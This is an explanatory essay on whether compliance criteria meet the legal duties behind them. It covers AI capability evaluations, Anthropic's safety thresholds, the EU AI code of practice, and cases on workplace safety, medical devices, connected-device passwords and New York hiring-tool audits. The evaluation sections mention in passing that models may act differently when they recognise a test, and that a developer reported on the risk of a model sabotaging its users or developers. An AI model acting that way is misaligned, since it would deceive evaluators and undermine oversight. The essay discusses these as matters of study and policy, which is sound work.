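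Developers don't always make the effort to draw out a model's full ability. In October 2024 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as taking the best of several answers or having the model reason step by step. It thought it was unlikely to have substantially underestimated the models' abilities as a result, and it began tracking such gaps. Software bugs and refusals to answer can also lower a model's score even when it has the ability being tested. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test.

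A benchmark score can also overstate how well a model handles new problems, if its developer trained it on the test questions or on very similar ones. The score is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do on the benchmark's tasks, but not on what it can do at work.

### Equal benchmark scores and unequal work

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index of capability. It also gives models tasks from its own work and grades the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. Hong (November 2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met that standard. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, although the two scored about the same on the index.

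A month earlier, the index had failed to match the work in a different way. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the predecessors of those two models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%, but they had different strengths on benchmarks. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) gives Astra an overall score of 166 and Fable 164, with Astra ahead in mathematics and Fable ahead in software engineering by 167 to 164.

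Hong and colleagues give several reasons for the gap between how models perform on benchmarks and how they perform at real work. Benchmarks tend to contain tasks that are easy to grade, their makers often design them to separate new models from old ones, and developers sometimes train models to do well on them. Real tasks also require a model to gather context and handle complications that nobody has written down.

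The hand-graded results have limits too. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the October round in *The Epoch Brief*. It had 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short articles. With so few tasks, one complete failure would lower a model's average by nine points. All the tasks came from one organisation, whose staff also set the standard. Still, a 17-point gap between two models with nearly equal index scores is a good reason not to substitute such an index for a test of the actual use, whether that is drafting reports or helping someone make a weapon.

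### When a developer cannot rule a capability out

A low score doesn't prove that a model lacks a capability, so a developer can decide in advance what to do while the answer is uncertain. Anthropic's safety policy named capabilities that would require stricter safeguards. One threshold was the ability to "significantly assist" people with basic scientific training in obtaining, producing or deploying chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic explained that the stricter safeguards applied if a model reached the threshold or if the company had not yet determined that the model was "sufficiently far below" it.

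Anthropic applied the stricter level for the first time in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) states that the company had not determined whether the model needed these safeguards but "could not rule out the need". Opus 4 had done clearly better than the previous model on some weapons-related tasks, including ones about acquiring viruses, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Anthropic added filters that block certain information about biological weapons and over 100 security controls to protect the model from theft. The company ruled out the need for the next level up.

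This rule gives the developer a reason to test properly, because doubt leads to more protection. In most of the AI Act's procedures, by contrast, an authority that doubts a product has to prove its case. The rule also let the company act before it had an answer, which matters because, as Anthropic notes, determining a model's status takes longer as the model gets closer to a threshold.

The weak point is the phrase "sufficiently far below", because the company set the threshold, ran or commissioned the tests and decided what distance was sufficient. The precaution was also fairly easy to take in 2025, since the safeguards were ready and the company expected only moderate extra computing costs and some wrongly blocked questions. A developer without suitable safeguards would have to delay its product, so it would be under much more pressure to conclude that the model was safe.

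In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the company's threshold for automating AI research. But it said that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. So it published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its users or developers, as it had promised to do for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy with a new version built around risk reports covering all its models in use.

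Even the definition of a threshold may need correcting. Readers pointed out that the new policy's wording on AI research could mean either doubling the speed of AI progress or doubling researchers' productivity, and the company clarified in April that it meant the first. In May it revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. Such changes may well improve a policy, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a company changed a threshold to improve it or because a model was about to reach it. One change made in April 2026 could help, because it lets the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of the risk reports and approve the reviewers.

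### What the EU's code asks of developers

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, and stricter rules for the most capable of them. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes a way to meet these rules, and its chapter on safety and security covers the stricter ones. The independent experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under this chapter, according to their statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

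The code is voluntary, and following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the rules took effect in August 2025, with the Commission due to begin enforcing them a year later.

The chapter requires the developer to define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model hasn't reached, and to proceed only if it determines that the risks are acceptable. It doesn't require full understanding of the model. The developer must add a safety margin to allow for factors such as poor elicitation, later improvements in capability, and people getting around safeguards. The code requires only that this margin be "appropriate" and gives no figure for it.

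The code is more specific about testing effort. Developers must elicit the model's capabilities with methods that are at least state of the art and at least as good as those the relevant misusers could manage, and they must give the model the tools it will probably have when deployed. As an example, the code suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations. It defines "state of the art" as the forefront of research, "beyond best practice". The Commission's request for standards on high-risk AI used the same phrase to mean accepted good practice, so an evaluation method that most companies don't yet use could be compulsory under the code but optional under those standards.

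An assessor can check several of these duties from records, but would need considerable expertise to judge whether elicitation was good enough. Published documents help a little. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared eight developers' reports on their elicitation with the code's rule. The reported methods included flexible computing limits in hacking tests and scoring the best of five attempts in some weapons-related tests.

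The code also requires outside evaluators, with two exceptions. A developer may go ahead without them if an early search, such as a public call open for 20 working days, finds nobody qualified, as long as the developer allows for the extra uncertainty. It may also go ahead without them if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. To qualify, the new model must score no higher on simple benchmarks of general and dangerous capabilities, apart from negligible differences, and the developer must know of no other difference that would materially raise the risk. Epoch AI's results suggest the first condition is weak, because models with nearly equal benchmark scores can differ a lot in practice. The second condition covers such differences only if the developer has noticed them, which is less likely without the full evaluation.

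### Four replacements for full understanding

The requirement to "properly understand" a system usefully applies to the person who can intervene, and a trial with planted errors can measure much of that understanding. However, the law doesn't require such a trial. If the finished standard accepts a training certificate as proof, the duty will achieve little, because overseers like A will pass while most errors reach patients. A better criterion for each system would be the hit rate and false-alarm rate of typical overseers. This criterion would not work well for fairness, because people often disagree about which outputs are wrong.

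A rule that applies whenever a dangerous capability "cannot be ruled out" accounts for the fact that tests can't prove a model lacks that capability. Taken literally, though, the rule would cover every model and every danger, because such proof is never available. A workable version has to set a point at which the evidence is good enough, so it requires a safety margin instead of proof.

A safety margin can at least be based on evidence. Suppose a developer decides that a model would be dangerous if it completed 50% of a set of weapons-related tasks. With a ten-point margin, stricter safeguards start at 40%, so a model that completes 35% passes. But if a determined group with better tools could add 20 points, the model's real level is 55%. The developer could check how much earlier models' scores rose after outsiders worked on them, and the code does mention the accuracy of past assessments.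 If five earlier scores had risen by 4, 7, 12, 15 and 21 points, a ten-point margin would have been too small three times. Past gains may not predict the next one, however. Anthropic's first policy had a margin meant to cover a sixfold increase in scale, and in October 2024 the company conceded that its techniques could not give confident predictions of that kind.

Developers can also disclose what they did not test. This takes little effort and helps outsiders decide what to test next. The code partly requires it, because developers must report their assumptions and uncertainties, the resources evaluators had, and the foreseeable conditions under which their safety argument would fail. They must also supply at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation. But that report goes to the Commission's AI Office, not to a hospital. Nobody can list everything that remains untested, so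 a developer could also hide the important gaps in a long list or write something too vague to be proved wrong.

A standard could require developers, for each gap they disclose, to name a task or a group of people and state how much testing they did. "Performance may vary" would not meet that requirement. The developer of the X-ray system could meet it by disclosing that it tested the system on only 40 images from portable scanners and none from children. The hospital could then plant its test errors among images of those two kinds.

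## Cases that compare meeting the criterion with meeting the duty

In a few cases, a court, a regulator or a group of researchers has directly asked whether meeting a criterion amounts to meeting the duty behind it. The best-documented cases concern workplace safety, medical devices, connected devices and hiring software.

People mostly compare a criterion with the duty behind it when they suspect a failure. The Commission does not sue a country whose rule works, and researchers have little to publish about a standard that works. The cases therefore show how a criterion can fall short, but not how often. Estimating the frequency would require drawing standards at random from the lists in the Official Journal and testing complying products against the legal duty. Some failures also stay hidden because the company that knows about one may prefer not to publish it.

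### Workplace safety and "reasonably practicable"

A European directive of 1989 makes employers responsible for keeping workers safe and healthy "in every aspect related to the work". A British Act of 1974 already required employers to ensure safety, but only "so far as is reasonably practicable", and made breaching that duty a crime. The European Commission believed that this qualifier fell short of the directive. It first complained in 1997, sued in 2005 and lost in the European Court of Justice in 2007 (*Commission v United Kingdom*).

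According to the British government, the qualifier was stricter than it sounds. An employer had to prove that the money, time or trouble needed to prevent a risk was grossly disproportionate to the risk, and the courts did not consider the employer's finances. Suppose a machine guard costs £15,000 and would prevent injuries valued at £10,000. An employer could decline to fit it under an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits, but probably not under the British test, because a cost one and a half times the benefit is hardly grossly disproportionate.

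The Commission objected to weighing costs at all, because the directive's preamble says that safety should not be subordinated to "purely economic considerations". The directive allows governments to limit employers' responsibility only for unusual and unforeseeable circumstances, or for exceptional events that nobody could have avoided even with all due care. The Commission also relied on the drafting history, in which the Council's working party had rejected a request from Britain and Ireland to include "reasonably practicable" in the directive.

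But the Commission also conceded that the duty did not require a workplace with zero risk. It accepted that an employer might judge some risks too small to need precautions, provided the employer remained responsible if an accident followed. Although it called the duty absolute, it was mainly arguing for strict liability, meaning liability without fault. The Court found nothing in the directive that required strict liability, and the rejected amendment did not change its conclusion. The two countries had wanted the extra words because their courts had to read statutes literally, so the rejection did not show that the other governments wanted strict liability.

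The Court never answered the remaining question of whether the qualifier reduced the safety that employers had to provide. It dismissed the action because the Commission had to prove the breach and had not explained clearly enough what the duty required apart from liability after an accident. It did not rule that "reasonably practicable" satisfied the directive. Stewart (2007), in *The Oracle has spoken*, a commentary for Scottish lawyers, complained of "more than usually Delphic obscurity". Brent McDonald warned in the New Law Journal that the matter might not be over, because the Advocate General's opinion, though it supported dismissal, left such clauses open to challenge.

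An authority enforcing Article 10 of the AI Act could lose in the same way. If it can't say how many label errors the duty allows, it can't show that a provider's criterion allows too many. It would also be in a worse position than the British prosecutor, because the presumption of conformity leaves it to prove that the provider did not meet the duty, whereas the British employer had to prove that a precaution was not reasonably practicable.

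The British government also told the Court that the UK had long recorded one of the lowest numbers of workplace accidents in the EU. This was the only evidence in the judgment about whether the criterion protected anyone, and it is weak because countries differ in their industries and in how fully they report accidents.

### "As far as possible" for medical devices

EU directives from the 1990s required medical device manufacturers to reduce risks "as far as possible". Manufacturers showed that they had done so by using ISO 14971, a risk management standard that later supplied wording for the draft AI standard on risk management. An annex to the 2007 edition of ISO 14971 discussed a different goal, reducing risks to a level "as low as reasonably practicable", which allows a manufacturer to consider cost.

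After objections to this mismatch and others, the European edition of 2012 gained new annexes listing where the standard departed from the law. BSI's *BS EN ISO 14971:2012* (2012), the version from Britain's standards body, warns that for all the essential requirements "conformity is not entirely achieved" by following the standard alone. The certification company LRQA summarised the differences, which included these:

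- Manufacturers had to take every risk into account, even negligible ones.
- They had to reduce all risks as far as possible and weigh them against the device's benefits, whether or not they considered the risks acceptable.
- They could not use "as low as reasonably practicable" to stop reducing a risk on economic grounds.

Team-NB (2015), an association of notified bodies (the independent assessors), pointed out that the standard's own requirements were identical in the 2007, 2009 and 2012 versions. A manufacturer could follow the same procedure as before and learn from the annexes that this was no longer enough to meet the law's requirements.

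Manufacturers, assessors and authorities then read the annexes in different ways, according to the Notified Bodies Recommendation Group (2015). In a later consensus paper, the Notified Bodies Recommendation Group (2017) objected that under a strict reading of "as far as possible", manufacturers would not know when they had reduced risk enough to sell a device, and patients might have less access to safe and affordable devices. Suppose one extra sensor cuts a pump's dangerous failures from ten per million uses to two, a second cuts them to one, and a third to 0.9. If cost doesn't count, the manufacturer has to fit the third sensor, and a fourth if that would reduce failures further. The objection is good, although manufacturers pay the notified bodies that assess them, so both had an interest in a workable limit.

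The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices defines reducing risks "as far as possible" as reducing them as far as possible without worsening the balance between benefit and risk. A manufacturer may therefore leave a third sensor out of a pump if the sensor would make the pump harder to use in an emergency, but the definition does not mention cost.

According to BSI's *European standard for risk management of medical devices is amended*, the European version of the 2019 edition at first had no annexes relating it to the law, and an amendment later added them without changing the technical content. BSI's list of standards cited in the Official Journal now includes the amended standard. However, the consultancy NAMSA's *Risk Management for MDR* notes that the standard does not address the regulation's first two general requirements, and that the difference between "as far as possible" and "as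 low as reasonably practicable" remains. The second of those requirements contains the new definition. The standard therefore still covers the process of managing risk, but manufacturers have to use the law itself to determine how much risk reduction is enough.

The AI risk standard similarly leaves acceptable risk levels to the provider. The objection from 2012 applies less strongly here, because Article 9 of the AI Act requires a judgement that the remaining risk is acceptable. But an annex listing what the standard doesn't cover would be just as useful for AI. It would take little effort to write and would stop providers from assuming that the criterion has replaced the duty.

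### A connected device without a password

EU law on radio equipment requires many internet-connected products to avoid harming networks, protect personal data and guard against fraud. The three parts of the standard EN 18031 turn these duties into technical checks. On 28 January 2025 the European Commission (2025) decided to cite all three, but restricted when meeting them creates a presumption of conformity with the law.

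The best-known restriction concerns passwords. Two clauses of the standard allowed a manufacturer to let users choose not to set or use a password. A baby monitor could therefore have satisfied the clauses even if anyone who found it online could watch the child. The Commission withheld the presumption of conformity from any device that gives users this choice.

Another restriction concerns software updates on equipment that handles money. The standard offered several ways to secure an update, including digital signatures, secure communication and access control. The European Commission found that none of these methods was enough on its own to protect financial assets, so the standard's assessment criteria could not ensure that a device met the duty on fraud. A secure connection, for example, protects an update on its way to a payment terminal but doesn't help if an attacker has already altered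 it at the source. The Commission also excluded the sections headed "rationale" and "guidance" from the presumption, because they explain requirements but don't set them.

Manufacturers could still use the standard, but those whose products fall under the password restriction must have a notified body assess them instead of doing it themselves. The Commission closed the gap before the duties began to apply in August 2025, so no manufacturer could rely on it.

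This is the clearest success among the four cases. Officials did not need a numerical threshold to describe a product that would pass the checks and still leave its owner exposed. They could look for similar counterexamples in the AI standard on data, such as a collection of X-rays that satisfies every clause even though most of the pneumonia cases from portable scanners are mislabeled.

### New York's audits of hiring software

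American federal law prohibits employers from discriminating by race or sex, but applicants can rarely find out how hiring software treats different groups. New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, addresses this through disclosure. Employers that use certain automated hiring tools must have an independent auditor audit the tools for bias every year, publish a summary of the results, and notify applicants (NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, *Automated Employment Decision Tools*, 2023). The law sets no limit on how much bias a tool may show in the audit.

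The main figure in each audit is the impact ratio:

- selection rate = people selected / people who applied
- impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance. The selection rates are 50% and 40%, so the women's impact ratio is 0.8. This is exactly the threshold of the four-fifths rule in federal hiring guidelines. Under that rule, enforcement agencies generally regard a lower ratio as evidence of "adverse impact" on the group.

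The rule is easy to apply, but it can give odd results:

| Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio | Four-fifths rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.80 | Just met |
| 5 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0.60 | Not met |
| 5,000 of 10,000 | 4,100 of 10,000 | 0.82 | Met |
| 990 of 1,000 | 900 of 1,000 | 0.91 | Met |

With ten applicants of each sex, selecting one more woman would raise the ratio from 0.6 to 0.8, so the low ratio may be due to chance. With 10,000 of each, chance would almost never produce a gap of nine percentage points, yet the employer is above the 0.8 threshold. A tool that accepts 99% of men and 90% of women has a ratio of 0.91, although it rejects women ten times as often.

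The ratio is also not the legal test of discrimination. The federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) has called the four-fifths rule "merely a rule of thumb". Under the statute, an employer can defend a practice that disadvantages a group if it proves that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business. The applicants can still win if the employer refused a less discriminatory alternative. Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, criticise computer scientists for taking the rule out of this legal context, renaming it the "disparate impact metric" and building it into software for checking fairness. A developer can meet the metric by adjusting a tool until the ratio reaches 0.81, without finding out whether the tool measures anyone's ability to do the job.

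### How few audits employers published

In autumn 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for up to 30 minutes each, as a determined applicant might. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) reports that they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit.

The other employers may not have broken the law, which covers a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two companies can therefore use identical software and have different obligations, depending on how each describes its hiring process. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer was breaking the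 law or not covered by it, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8. But auditors told researchers in a companion study that many tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer took down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though its reason isn't publicly known. Employers have a reason to withhold bad results, because fines under the city's law are capped at about $547,500 a year, while a published ratio of 0.6 could help applicants win a much larger federal lawsuit.

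By November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues had collected 116 audits, and 53% of them contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This conflicts with the earlier finding less than it appears to, because one audit contains many ratios. If every audit reported 20 ratios, each with an independent 3% chance of being below 0.8, 46% of audits would include at least one ratio below 0.8.

Missing data were a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, the calculations left out applicants who had not given their race or sex. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women advance, for a ratio of 0.9, and the sex of another 25 applicants is unknown. If all 25 were women whom the tool rejected, the women's selection rate would be 45 out of 125, or 36%, and the ratio would fall to 0.72. If the tool had selected those 25 women instead, the ratio would rise to 1.12. Gerchick and colleagues applied this method to the real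 audits and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that such extreme cases are unlikely. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the others, the figure was 28%.

Some audits barely tested the tool in use. The law permits "test data" when an employer has too few real applicants, and at least one auditor used randomly generated scores. These will show roughly equal treatment of every group, whatever the software does. For tools that score applicants, the audit compares the share of each group that scored above the median. An employer that interviews only the top 5% could pass easily even if nearly all the people it interviewed were men.

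Enforcement did not make up for these weaknesses. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance where the city had found one. These instances remain potential, for the reasons that Wright and colleagues give. The comptroller's announcement, which the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, says that the city had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit, which is when enforcement matters most. The city has promised to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits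 Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DCI sells bias audits, so it would benefit from stricter enforcement.

The four-fifths rule may soon lose its federal backing. On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines containing it "embrace an unconstitutional reading" of the civil rights statute. The federal personnel office, OPM, has since removed references to the guidelines from its hiring regulations. In July the National Law Review reported that the EEOC planned to rescind its part of them, with final action projected for November 2026 and the change taking effect from January 2027. The statute's provisions on unequal outcomes would stay in force. New York's auditors would still have to calculate the ratios, because the city's law never mentioned the four-fifths rule. But readers would have even less guidance on which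 ratios should worry them.

### Symbolic compliance

Gerchick and colleagues mention a fear of "audit washing", in which an audit makes a company look fair without making it fairer. The American sociologist Lauren Edelman had developed a general account of this problem long before anyone audited hiring software. In an article of 1992 and later in the book *Working Law* (2016), Edelman studied how employers responded to civil rights laws that banned discrimination without defining it. The process went roughly as follows:

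1. Employers could not tell what the law required, so they created visible signs of attention to it, such as a written policy, an equal-opportunity office or a complaints procedure.
2. Lawyers and personnel managers spread these arrangements from company to company until they seemed normal.
3. People came to treat the arrangements as compliance, whether or not they changed who got hired or promoted.
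4. Judges accepted them as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether they worked.

Edelman called the result symbolic compliance and argued that organisations had in effect come to define the law meant to regulate them. Edelman and several colleagues examined more than 1,000 federal court opinions and found that this kind of deference had grown over the decades.

The account fits process duties in technical standards uncomfortably well. EU law even formalises the fourth step through the presumption of conformity. One important difference is that the Commission reviews the criterion before the presumption applies, and the EN 18031 decision shows that this review can identify an empty criterion.

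One criticism of Edelman's account is that it is hard to refute. A complaints office counts as substantive if it helps people and symbolic if it doesn't, so the label may only describe the result. Edelman did accept that symbolic arrangements can become effective, for instance by giving someone inside the company a position that lets them press for change.

In a 2006 study, three other sociologists, Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly, compared 708 American workplaces over three decades to see which diversity programmes worked. Where employers made a particular person or committee responsible for diversity, the share of women and Black people in management tended to rise afterwards. Diversity training had little effect. Employers chose their own programmes, so the comparison is not as strong as an experiment, but it is good evidence that some process duties affect outcomes.

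Local Law 144 may also have had some effects. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it used automated hiring tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York. The researchers think the law is most likely to change the industry by making employers measure and discuss what their tools do. Nobody knows whether applicants face less discrimination as a result, because there are no comparable figures from before the law, and the audits give no figures for the human recruiters applicants would otherwise face.

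Researchers could apply the 2006 study's method to AI standards. Providers will differ in when they adopt practices such as a second reader for every label, so researchers could compare error rates before and after each change. Providers would need to report those rates in a consistent form, which New York did not require of its auditors.
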